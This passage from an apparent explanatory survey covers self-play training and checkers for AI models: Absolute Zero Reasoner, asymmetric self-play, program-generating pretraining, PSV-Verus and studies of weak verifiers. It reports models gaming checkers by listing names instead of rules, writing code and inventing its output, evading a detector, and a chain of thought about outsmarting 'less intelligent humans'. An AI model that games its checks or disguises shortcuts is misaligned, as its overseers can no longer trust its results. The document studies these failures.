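AI mathematics has since moved far beyond the 2024 result, and much of the progress comes from general language models that write Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that its best system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős. A basic system, in which a language model wrote proof attempts and Lean checked them in alternation, solved the same nine, though at greater cost on the hardest ones. A large specialised search may therefore matter less than it did.

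Translating whole proofs into Lean has also become much faster. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI system had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mitchell Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) describes how mathematicians now use AI to check their own papers in Lean.

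Someone still has to check the statement that each of these proofs proves. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had published with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. He also discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, because if one of them described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one and the theorem would be false.

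A mistranslated statement was less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mathlib's maintainers had already checked its statement of the hypothesis, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, so nobody had to rely on a new translation. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no version for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the next day that the code proves Mathlib's statement.

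## Absolute Zero Reasoner: a model that sets and solves its own coding tasks

When AlphaProof practised on variants of a hard theorem, a separate language model wrote the variants and was not rewarded for writing useful ones. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a single language model, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, both to set tasks and to solve them. The model writes short Python programs, which become puzzles, and then tries to solve the puzzles, while a Python interpreter checks its answers. The developers supplied only one example task, a program that returns its input unchanged.

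The model had been trained on a large amount of human writing before it set its first task, so the phrase "with Zero Data" in the paper's subtitle does not describe all of its training.

### Alice and Bob

The idea of one agent inventing tasks for another goes back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) gave it a simple form, in which two versions of the same agent, called Alice and Bob, take turns in a small simulated world, such as a maze with a door and a light switch. Alice acts first, perhaps by opening the door. Bob then has to undo what Alice did or, if the world resets in between, do it again.

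Apart from a scaling factor, Bob loses one point per step. Alice earns Bob's step count minus Alice's own, or zero if that is negative. Suppose an episode lasts at most 30 steps and Alice sets a task in 5. If Bob needs 12 steps, Alice earns 7. If Bob never finishes, Bob's time counts as the remaining 25 steps, and Alice earns 20. If the task takes Alice 12 steps and Bob fails, Alice earns only 6. Alice therefore does best with the shortest tasks that Bob can't do yet, which tend to lie just beyond Bob's ability.

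In a world that resets, Alice can't set an impossible task, because Alice has just done it. When Bob has to undo the task instead, this holds only if the world is reversible. For worlds small enough that policies can be stored in a table, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that once neither agent can improve by changing only its own policy, Bob knows the quickest way from any state to any other, because Alice could otherwise earn points by setting a task that Bob does slowly.

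In an experiment with a hallway of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because random walks rarely go far and Bob never practised long trips. An Alice that learned from its rewards began with easy trips and moved on to longer ones.

### One program, three kinds of puzzle

Unlike Alice, who communicates a task by doing it, the Absolute Zero Reasoner represents a task as a program, an input and an output, and makes a puzzle by hiding one of the three.

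| Puzzle | The solver sees | The solver supplies | The interpreter accepts the answer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | The output | It equals the stored output |
| Abduction | Program and output | An input | The program turns it into that output |
| Induction | Five input–output pairs and a message | A program | It also gives the right outputs for hidden inputs |

One program in the paper sorts a list of numbers, multiplies the smallest by the length of the list, the next by one less, and so on, then returns the total. For the list [1, 2, 2, 3] it computes 1×4 + 2×3 + 2×2 + 3×1, which is 17. In a deduction puzzle, the solver would have to work out this total.

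In an abduction puzzle, the model would have to find a list that gives 17. Many lists do, and the interpreter accepts any of them, which is fair because the puzzle doesn't specify the original one. One of these lists is [17], because the program multiplies a single number by one. The model can therefore answer in one step, without working backwards through the calculation, and still receive full credit.

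Induction has a different weakness because infinitely many programs fit any five examples. The proposer therefore also writes a message to the solver about the program. The message for the sorting program describes the rule in full, but the one for another program in the paper contains only a question about whether the solver can determine the rule. Zhao and colleagues put no constraints on the message, so no check covers this part of the task.

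### From proposal to reward

Suppose the model is about to propose the sorting program for a deduction puzzle. Its prompt contains six earlier tasks and instructions to write something different that demands "deep algorithmic reasoning". The prompt describes the result as an I.Q. test for a "test subject". The model replies with a program and the input [1, 2, 2, 3], and three checks follow:

1. **It runs.** Python executes the program on the input, and the program has to return something without an error.
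2. **It is safe.** The program may not use any of 15 listed Python modules and functions, including those for random numbers, dates, and starting other processes.
3. **Two runs agree.** Python calls the program twice on the same input and compares the results.

If the proposal passes, Python's result, 17, becomes the answer key. The design's greatest strength is that the proposer never has to know the answer, and the key can't contain the mistakes found in human-written collections.

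The third check can pass programs that are not deterministic. Zhao and colleagues define a valid program as one that, for every input, gives the same output each time, but they test this with only two calls on one input to limit computation. Two calls catch a program that returns how many times it has run. But both calls happen in one Python process, and by default Python can order a set of strings differently each time it starts. A program that lists the members of such a set would pass, yet might give a different answer in the next process. The stored key would then be one of several possible answers, and the solver could not determine which.

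The checks also reject good tasks, such as programs with random results, which could teach a model about probability. Zhao and colleagues hope to include these programs in future versions.

The system stores every proposed task that passes the checks, even if it later earns no reward. It uses these stored tasks as examples to show the proposer, and as extra puzzles when a batch has too few valid new ones. Difficulty affects what the proposer learns to write, but only the checks can keep a task out of training.

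Next the same model tries to solve the puzzle. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong but properly formatted one earns −0.5, and a badly formatted one earns −1. A proposal that fails the checks also counts as badly formatted.

The marking code for deduction, as the paper prints it, loads the program and then evaluates the solver's answer as a Python expression. If the solver wrote f([1, 2, 2, 3]) instead of 17, the expression would apparently evaluate to 17 and earn full marks without any reasoning. Zhao and colleagues do not report answers of this kind, but a check that uses the interpreter is still only as strict as its marking code.

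The update then subtracts from each reward the average for the same role and kind of puzzle, six averages in all, and divides by the standard deviation. If half of the deduction answers in a batch are right and the rest are wrong but well formatted, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.75, so right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares answers to the same puzzle, so a puzzle that the model always solves has no effect on the update. With Absolute Zero Reasoner's averages, a correct answer to such a puzzle still scores above average.

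Before this training begins, the model writes the first few hundred valid tasks, starting from the one example. Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without that example.

### How hard the proposer should aim

The solver attempts each new task eight times, and its success rate determines the proposer's reward. The reward is zero if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate, so two correct answers out of eight give a reward of 0.75.

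What does this encourage on average? Call the solver's true chance of success p. Without the exception for all or nothing, the average reward would be 1 − p. Cancelling the reward when all eight attempts succeed changes nothing, because it would have been zero anyway. Cancelling it when all eight fail takes away a reward of 1, and that happens with probability (1 − p)⁸. The expected reward is therefore

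(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

| True solve rate | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

On average, the reward is highest for tasks with a solve rate of about 26%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' description of the reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, though it leans towards harder ones. The solver's results vary most, and so are most informative, at a solve rate of 50%.

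With n attempts per task, the best solve rate for the proposer is 1 − n^(−1/(n−1)). With 64 attempts, that would be about 6%, because even a very hard task would rarely go completely unsolved. Measuring difficulty more precisely, with more attempts, would therefore push the proposer towards tasks that the solver almost always fails.

The proposer's reward also doesn't depend on why a task is hard. A program could do pages of arithmetic and return only the remainder after division by four. It would pass all three checks, and its answer key would be correct. But a solver that guessed would be right about a quarter of the time, so the proposer would earn 0.65 on average, the highest expected reward for any task. The solver would also be rewarded for its lucky guesses.

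The paper doesn't show the model settling on tasks like this, and there is some evidence against it. By standard measures, the proposed programs became more complex and more varied during training, although the reward didn't include these measures. But complicated programs aren't necessarily instructive. When the solver rebuilt programs from examples, its versions were on average slightly simpler than the proposer's originals, which suggests that the proposer sometimes added complexity that only made the code harder to read.

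### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, most of them versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and tested them on three sets of coding problems and six sets of mathematics problems. These models were small even in 2025, and their scores are far below those of today's leading models. It is more useful to compare them with similar models trained on problems that people had collected.

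| 7-billion-parameter model | Collected problems | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero, from Coder | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder (rule-based reward), from Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 base, before training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero, from base | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
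| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from base | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

Absolute Zero scored 50.4 when it started from the Coder version, which Alibaba had specialised for programming, and easily beat the other models that started there. Its best rival, Open-Reasoner-Zero, scored 48.6 but started from the general base model. When Absolute Zero also started from the base model, it lost to Open-Reasoner-Zero by 1.8 points. These results suggest that practice on self-made puzzles came close to practice on tens of thousands of collected problems, and beat it in some settings.

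The gain in mathematics is more surprising, since the model practised only on code. The Coder version's average maths score rose by 15.2 points. Zhao and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on collected coding problems, but four of those started from a version of Qwen that was already good at mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from Coder gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than 15.2.

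The maths average weights all six tests equally, and some are short. On a 30-question competition paper from 2024, the Coder version's score rose from 6.7% to 20.0%, or four more correct answers. A 1.8-point lead in an average of such scores doesn't mean much by itself.

Coding scores improved less evenly. The Coder version gained 11.8 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, but only 0.3 on a set of basic Python exercises. On the version of HumanEval with extra tests, the 14-billion-parameter base model's score fell from 78.0% to 70.7%.

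Larger Coder models gained more overall. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion one 10.2 and the 14-billion one 13.2. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which started out much weaker on these tests, rose only from 16.0 to 19.2. A rival method, SimpleRL, raised the same model to 20.5 using 8,500 collected mathematics problems.

### How much the trained proposer adds

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using the 7-billion base model.

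| Version | Code | Maths | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Deduction puzzles only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| No induction puzzles | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Proposer sees no earlier tasks | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No reward for proposing | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |

In the version without a reward for proposing, the model still wrote its own puzzles, but training improved only its solving. This version gained 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for the full system. So most of the benefit came from practice on puzzles that a pretrained model could write when asked. The learned choice of difficulty, the part that most resembles Alice, added 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues agree that training the proposer may not be the most critical factor for now, and they suspect that learning two roles at once causes some interference.

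Variety seems to matter more. Removing induction and hiding earlier tasks from the proposer each lowered the score by 3.0 points. Absolute Zero did not test the system with the validity checks switched off, but other researchers later did.

An appendix describes ideas that didn't work, several of which bear on what a checker can enforce. One was to make new programs build on old ones, in the hope that difficulty would compound. The proposer received one to three earlier programs, and a filter rejected any proposal that didn't use them all. But the model often wrote a program that called the earlier one and returned its result unchanged, which met the requirement without making anything harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest that running the code could detect this, but they left that for later work.

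Zhao and colleagues also tried removing hints from the puzzles. Comments often explained what a program did, which seemed to make the puzzles too easy. Removing them lowered performance significantly, perhaps because comments were the proposer's only way to pass hints to the solver, and some puzzles were unsolvable without them. Some programs also contained variables that could reveal the answer. Removing these lowered performance too, so the final system keeps both. They think the solver still does useful reasoning when it can see the answer. That may be true, but the solve rate then partly measures how well the solver reads hints.

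Other changes made little difference:

- rewarding the proposer for complex or varied programs
- adding puzzles in which the solver predicts which error a program will cause
- filling the initial store with problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews.

Training on the LeetCode problems improved coding scores early on, but those scores later levelled off at about the same point as with the model's own puzzles, and mathematics scores ended up lower.

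### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama version wrote an odd chain of thought (the text a model produces before its answer) while setting a deduction puzzle. It began with a plan to design an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" that would keep "machine learning models such as Snippi" guessing. The stated aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and the passage ended with a dedication to "the brains behind the future". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment". They report several concerning chains of thought from the Llama model and list the safe management of such systems as an open problem.

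The passage is less sinister in context. The model had been prompted to write a hard puzzle as an I.Q. test for someone else, and the reward favoured puzzles that the solver usually failed. Trained on a lot of fiction and internet posts, the model expressed this in the style of a comic-book villain, then wrote a Python puzzle. Nothing in the paper suggests that it tried to outsmart anyone in any other way, and one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about its goals.

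It does illustrate a limit of a reward that checks only answers. The proposer's reward depended on whether the program passed the checks and how often the solver succeeded, so the remark about humans could not lower it. But when a response earns an above-average reward, the update makes all of its text more likely, including the chain of thought. If this puzzle earned such a reward, training would have made the remark slightly more likely too. The paper doesn't give the puzzle's reward, so it is unclear whether this happened.

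The same limit shows up in more ordinary output. When a Coder model had to reconstruct the sorting program from examples, its reasoning contained many wrong sums. It concluded that [1, 2, 2, 3] should give 13 and [5] should give 0, although the examples gave 17 and 5. The checker tests only the final program, which was correct.

Outside tests give a better reason for concern. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the released 7- and 14-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models with the models they were trained from, using standard sets of harmful requests. Every model gave safe responses less often after self-play. The team also repeated the training for 200 steps, testing safety every ten steps, and found that it declined gradually, not suddenly.

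The most likely explanation is that training on Python puzzles doesn't reward a model for declining harmful requests, so any tendency it had to decline them can fade as its weights change.

### Did it use zero data?

During self-play, the Absolute Zero Reasoner received no questions, answers or worked solutions from people, apart from the trivial first example. By contrast, people usually supply the questions in ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The paper's algorithm does, however, require a pretrained language model.

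Pretraining had taught the model Python, English, the conventions of programming puzzles and a good deal of mathematics, all from human-written text. The starting model also had a large effect on the result. The same procedure added 13.2 points to a 14-billion-parameter Coder model and 3.2 to Llama. The puzzles seem to help a model use and extend what it already knows, though the experiments don't show how much they do of each. If self-play created the ability from nothing, the starting model would probably matter less.

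The developers also shaped the puzzles directly. They chose the three kinds of puzzle, and their instructions to the proposer suggest trees, heaps, graphs, dynamic programming and recursion as sources of difficulty.

The first version of the *Absolute Zero* abstract says that the system learns without "any external data". The abstract published at NeurIPS makes a slightly narrower claim, that it learns without "any external human or distillation data". Both describe the self-play stage and leave out what came before it.

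Other projects use similar labels. *J-Zero* (2026) calls its method self-evolution "from Zero Data". *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) starts from a version of Llama 3.2 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Its self-play matched reinforcement learning on a collected set of instructions, but "data-free" again describes only the last stage of training.

The difference also matters because a pretrained model already has the kind of knowledge about people that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted some systems to lack. Nothing in Python corresponds to "less intelligent humans", so the phrase must have come from what the model learned about people, and about stories of machines and people, before self-play began.

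### Starting from random weights

A language model can also start from random weights, as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) began with two such networks. The generator writes programs, and the learner reads their output and tries to predict each byte from the ones before it. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as bytes.) Neither network trains on anything a person wrote or recorded.

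The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a very simple computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Its language has eight instructions, such as adding one to a number, moving to the next memory cell, printing a byte or repeating a loop. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, which produces 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

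This setting drops the Absolute Zero Reasoner's validity checks. Every string of instructions is a working program, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets, wraps around at the end of its memory and stops at a fixed limit. Programs can also use randomness, since one instruction reads a random byte. The correct prediction is the byte the program printed next, so the setting needs no separate answer key.

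It is hard to decide which programs to reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict, but saw a fundamental flaw. A program can make any sequence harder to predict by mixing in random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. The Absolute Zero reward has the same flaw, as the tedious remainder puzzle shows, although its determinism check at least rules out pure noise.

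Their alternative rewards programs that continue what the learner has lately been learning:

r = | ∇L(y) · P(θ_half − θ_now) |

Here y is the program's output, and L(y) is the learner's average prediction error on it. The gradient ∇L(y) describes how that error would change with each of the learner's weights. The term in brackets is the difference between the weights halfway through training so far and the weights now, and P rescales it using the optimiser's current step sizes. The reward is large when training on y would change the weights along the path they have recently followed. It is small for a sequence the learner has mastered, because the gradient is close to zero. It is also small for noise, because the gradient points in directions unrelated to that path.

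Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several at small scale, and they tested variants with networks of one million parameters. The table gives the learner's error, in bits per byte, on material it had never trained on. Lower is better, and guessing every byte with equal probability would score 8.

| Generator | Web text | Small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded by the formula above | 5.34 | 5.96 |
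| Same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 7.14 |
| Rewarded for the measured drop in error | 7.40 | 7.59 |
| Untrained, writing random programs | 7.75 | 7.83 |
| Rewarded with the sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.59 |

The formula clearly helps, and reversing it does harm. In the shuffled row, rewards went to the wrong programs, but that version still kept about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs on text, and little more than a third on photographs. This is puzzling because shuffling should make the rewards meaningless. Some of the benefit must come from other parts of the procedure, which also replays old programs and makes small changes to promising ones.

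By round 512, the trained generator had written programs that print Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, with each number wrapping round after 255. A sample of 164 million random programs contained none of these.

### The scaling result and its limits

The main finding is about how the learner's error falls as compute increases. Cowsik and colleagues fitted the error on each kind of data with the curve L = E + A·C^(−α), where C is the compute used, E is a floor that more compute can't get below, and α sets how fast the error approaches the floor. On web text α was 0.123, compared with published values of 0.048 to 0.099 for models trained directly on text. At 0.123, ten times the compute removes about a quarter of the remaining gap to the floor. The self-play values were also somewhat higher than published ones on images and audio, but lower on code and formal mathematics.

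The models improved smoothly, and they got better at predicting text, photographs, speech, melodies and DNA even though they had trained only on the output of tiny programs. A similar α means that loss approaches its floor at a similar rate, but the floor is higher for self-play. In the small-scale test, the models reached 5.34 bits per byte on text, which is much better than guessing but far worse than a model that knows English would do.

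Cowsik and colleagues explain this by separating two things that models learn together from ordinary training data. The first is regularities such as copying, counting and nesting, which appear in almost any data and which a model can learn from programs. The second is facts about the world, such as who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763, which can't be computed the way the Fibonacci sequence can.

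The learner also gained some ability to infer a rule from examples in its input. Given pairs of bytes followed by their sums, it first copied earlier numbers, then got the low-order half of each sum right after about four examples and the whole sum by about eight. Models trained on random programs showed little sign of this ability. Models trained on hand-designed artificial grammars looked up stored pairs well but did poorly on the other tasks. They predicted text and code, where the grammars' nested structure fits, better than the self-play learner did, but were worse on images, music and speech.

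Cowsik and colleagues' work has much less human influence than the Absolute Zero Reasoner, but it still has some. They tuned settings such as the learning rate by checking the models' error on samples of web text and DNA, though this data never changed the weights directly. They also added ten shortcuts to the programming language, based on patterns common in programs that people write.

All of the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the models Zhao and colleagues trained. It is unknown whether the trend continues in models that large, and Cowsik and colleagues expect that continuing it may require a more expressive programming language. For now, a model that has learned nothing about people also can't help them much, an objection Kumar and Garrabrant raised against their own proposal.

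A more practical use would be to run self-play first and train on human data afterwards. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with a network of 24.4 million parameters. After self-play, it needed 320 million tokens of recorded sound to finish learning, compared with 496 million from a random start. For images, it needed 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. These figures exclude the self-play, on the grounds that one self-trained model can be the starting point for many others. By the end of training, the two versions were nearly equally accurate.

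## PSV-Verus and Self-Guided Self-Play: stricter checkers and the problems they admit

A checker that tests only the final result can reward a model for skipping the reasoning a task was meant to require. When the Absolute Zero Reasoner had to find a list that makes a program return 17, it could answer [17], which was legitimate because the task required nothing more. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior on tasks that explicitly require more.

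### A list in place of a rule

In each task, a model reads facts about a set of trains, such as which cars each train pulls and their colours, along with a label for each train, eastbound or westbound. The prompt asks for a minimal logical rule that captures the pattern behind the labels. Suppose train0 pulls a red car and is eastbound, and train1 pulls a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car.

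There are many equivalent ways to write a rule, so a program can't just compare the answer with a key. The usual checker applies the answer to the trains in the task and accepts it if every label is correct. But it also accepts an answer that only states that train0 is eastbound, which contains no rule and is useless for any other train.

To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues checked each one twice. Before the second check, they gave every train and car a new name but kept the colours and other properties the same. A real rule passes both checks because it never mentions a name, while a list of names fails the second.

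The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. These are the results for the 250 hardest, with models from 2025 and earlier:

| Model | Found a real rule | Listed names | Score on the first check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
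| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

On the first check alone, GPT-5 nano would look like the best model in the table, although it almost never found a rule. Across all the models tested, about 40 lists of names came from the easier half of the benchmark and more than 450 from the harder half, so models seem to list names when they can't find the pattern. GPT-5 mini listed names more often at higher effort settings, though it also found more real rules.

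Some lists were plain, and others were written as rules, such as one that makes a train eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Helff and colleagues suspect that training also pushes models to conceal the trick, but models may write their lists as rules simply because the task asks for a rule.

They attribute the lists to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), since no model trained without it produced any. But they had to assume which of OpenAI's models used RLVR, and two open models that did use it, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, produced no lists. Olmo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, produced 13.

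A training experiment gives firmer evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo 3 7B on these tasks for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the first check and the other with the stricter check, which uses new names. At around step 250, the first copy's reward began to exceed what it would have earned under the stricter check, and the gap reached about 3.5 out of 10 points by the end. The second copy never developed a gap.

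One extra step in the checker therefore removed the incentive to list names, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model could still describe each eastbound train by its full set of cars and colours, and that answer would pass the check after any renaming.

### What a faulty checker teaches

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the arithmetic experiment in which a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python" and the model stopped doing the sums. With a correct checker, their models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They also planted other flaws in the checker, with widely varying results.

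| Flaw in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off below the clean run |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to near zero |
| Accepts near misses | Levels off below the clean run |
| Accepts near misses on one side only | Ends lower than with near misses on both sides |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises late, to about the same level |
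| Rejects every answer in English | Rises later still |

The effect of a trigger word depends on the behaviour that comes with it. Models that opened with "Certainly!" mostly still did the arithmetic, but models that turned to Python wrote code and then made up its output, so training rewarded them for abandoning the arithmetic.

The checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at the start than the one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm. Egashira and colleagues think it steadily pushed the model's answers in that direction. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

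Rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other evaded the language detector by inserting repetitive words, but both still got better at arithmetic.

Using a perfect checker for one training step in ten mostly rescued the runs that had levelled off, but the run that collapsed needed it every second step.

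Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers can't, in general, tell from the training run alone whether a checker is accepting wrong answers. The same checker and model could appear in two situations, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. Training responds only to the checker's verdicts, so both situations produce the same answers, rewards and updates, and no monitor that relies on that record alone can tell them apart. Detecting the errors requires separate knowledge of which answers are right.

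They illustrate this with a task in which a small model replaces the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The checker tests only the last two digits, and each prompt contains a hint that starts with wrong digits but ends with the correct two. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues had first taught the model to copy the hint some of the time, so the experiment shows how strongly training can amplify a trick but gives little evidence of how often models discover one. When the training update also used the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers, accuracy reached 95.2%.

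Flaws that researchers plant may be worse than the ones in everyday test suites. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 basic Python exercises. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing about a hundred generated tests per exercise. After 400 training steps, the version with the weaker tests was only 0.20 percentage points behind on new problems, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely given the data.

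The weaker tests did reward bad code. They accepted 2,821 programs that failed the larger set, and an audit found real bugs in 47.6% of them, while the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the generated tests. But the share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly left existing errors uncorrected and makes no claim about larger models or longer runs. The result may differ from the train tasks because listing names works on all of those tasks, while each weak set of tests has its own gap.

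### Programs that come with proofs

Another response is to use a checker that accepts no wrong programs. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) built a self-play loop around Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They call the method PSV and the resulting model PSV-Verus.

Every problem in this loop is a formal specification. Its preconditions define which inputs a function has to handle, and its postconditions define what must be true of the output. For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postconditions are that the output is in the list and that no number in the list is larger.

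The solver writes the function and a proof, much of which is notes on why each loop works. In this example, one note is that the current maximum is at least as large as every number seen so far. Verus turns the program, the notes and the specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. It accepts the program only if the postconditions hold for every input that meets the preconditions, which no ordinary test suite can establish.

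Each round of the loop has four steps:

1. The solver attempts every specification in the pool ten times, and Verus checks each attempt.
2. Each specification gets a difficulty label based on the number of accepted attempts: "easy" for eight or more, "medium" for two to seven, "hard" for one and "impossible" for none.
3. The original model trains on the accepted programs, with at most one per specification, and becomes the next solver.
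4. The proposer reads twelve labelled specifications, three from each class, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. It repeats this with fresh examples until it has filled its quota, and the new specifications join the pool.

Unlike the proposer in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, this proposer earns no reward, and its weights never change. It adapts only because its prompt contains different examples each time. This gives it loose control over difficulty. The solver's average success rate was 55% on problems meant to be easy, 45% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones, with a very wide spread in each group.

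The solver learns only from programs that Verus accepts. Verus is sound, but it rejects some correct programs because it can't complete the proof, and no verifier for a general-purpose programming language can be both sound and complete. The usual RLVR update, which makes rejected answers less likely, would therefore sometimes steer the solver away from correct programs. Training only on accepted programs avoids this problem. It is a simple form of expert iteration, with repeated attempts and a strict filter in place of the tree search. However, the solver gets no credit for a correct program until it can also prove the program correct.

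### What the invented specifications added

Wilf and colleagues started from a coding model with 3 billion parameters and compared PSV-Verus with two alternatives. AlphaVerus, the earlier system, prompts a model with 50 worked examples and does no training in this comparison. The other trains in the same way as PSV-Verus but never adds new specifications to the pool. The table shows how often a single attempt succeeded on three benchmarks.

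| Method | Starting pool | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | – | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training without proposals | The benchmark's own specifications | 34.5% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| PSV-Verus | The benchmark's own specifications | 65.6% | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| Training without proposals | Dafny2Verus | – | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| PSV-Verus | Dafny2Verus | – | 25.3% | 16.2% |

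The headline 65.6% comes from a model that had practised on the 274 specifications it was tested on, though without human-written solutions. The last two rows are the cleaner test, because the model practised on one benchmark and was tested on the other two. Its advantage there is smaller but still clear.

When the proposer wrote 32,000 specifications per round instead of 4,000, the success rate on MBPP after practice on Dafny2Verus rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but the rate on HumanEval stayed at about 14%. Splitting a total of 1,000 new specifications across five rounds instead of using them all in one raised the success rate on Dafny2Verus from 21.0% to 42.3%.

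Wilf and colleagues then removed one part of the loop at a time and averaged nine scores, for one, five and ten attempts on each of three benchmarks. The full loop averaged 43.3%, compared with 40.9% without the difficulty labels and 38.7% when the proposer's prompt always had the same examples. As with the Absolute Zero Reasoner, variety mattered more than aiming at the right difficulty.

Verification mattered far more than either. When the solver trained on all its attempts, right or wrong, the average fell to 27.9%. On Dafny2Verus, this unverified version did slightly worse than a solver trained without any invented problems, succeeding on the first attempt 31.8% of the time compared with 34.5%.

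### A correct proof of very little

Wilf and colleagues describe Verus's output as a training signal that the solver can't exploit. That is true of the programs, barring bugs in Verus, but Verus doesn't evaluate the specification.

Every program satisfies a specification if no input meets its preconditions or if its postconditions are always true. A subtler flaw is a missing requirement. If a specification for finding the largest number in a list doesn't require the output to be in the list, Verus would accept a function that returns the largest integer the computer can store.

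*DafnyCert* (2026), a method for Dafny, another programming language with a built-in verifier, precisely defines the last kind of failure. A specification is weak if two accepted programs return different outputs for the same valid input, and the method looks for such a pair as evidence. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since some problems have several right answers.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models write poor specifications. Models were given a program in each of 762 tasks and wrote a specification and a proof for it. Of the 7,081 results that Verus accepted, only 104 had a provably trivial specification. But 23.6% failed at least one concrete test case, and Verus could prove only 46.8% equivalent to a reference specification. In one task, the function should return the shortest list in a collection. The model's specification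 required the output to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would allow [9].

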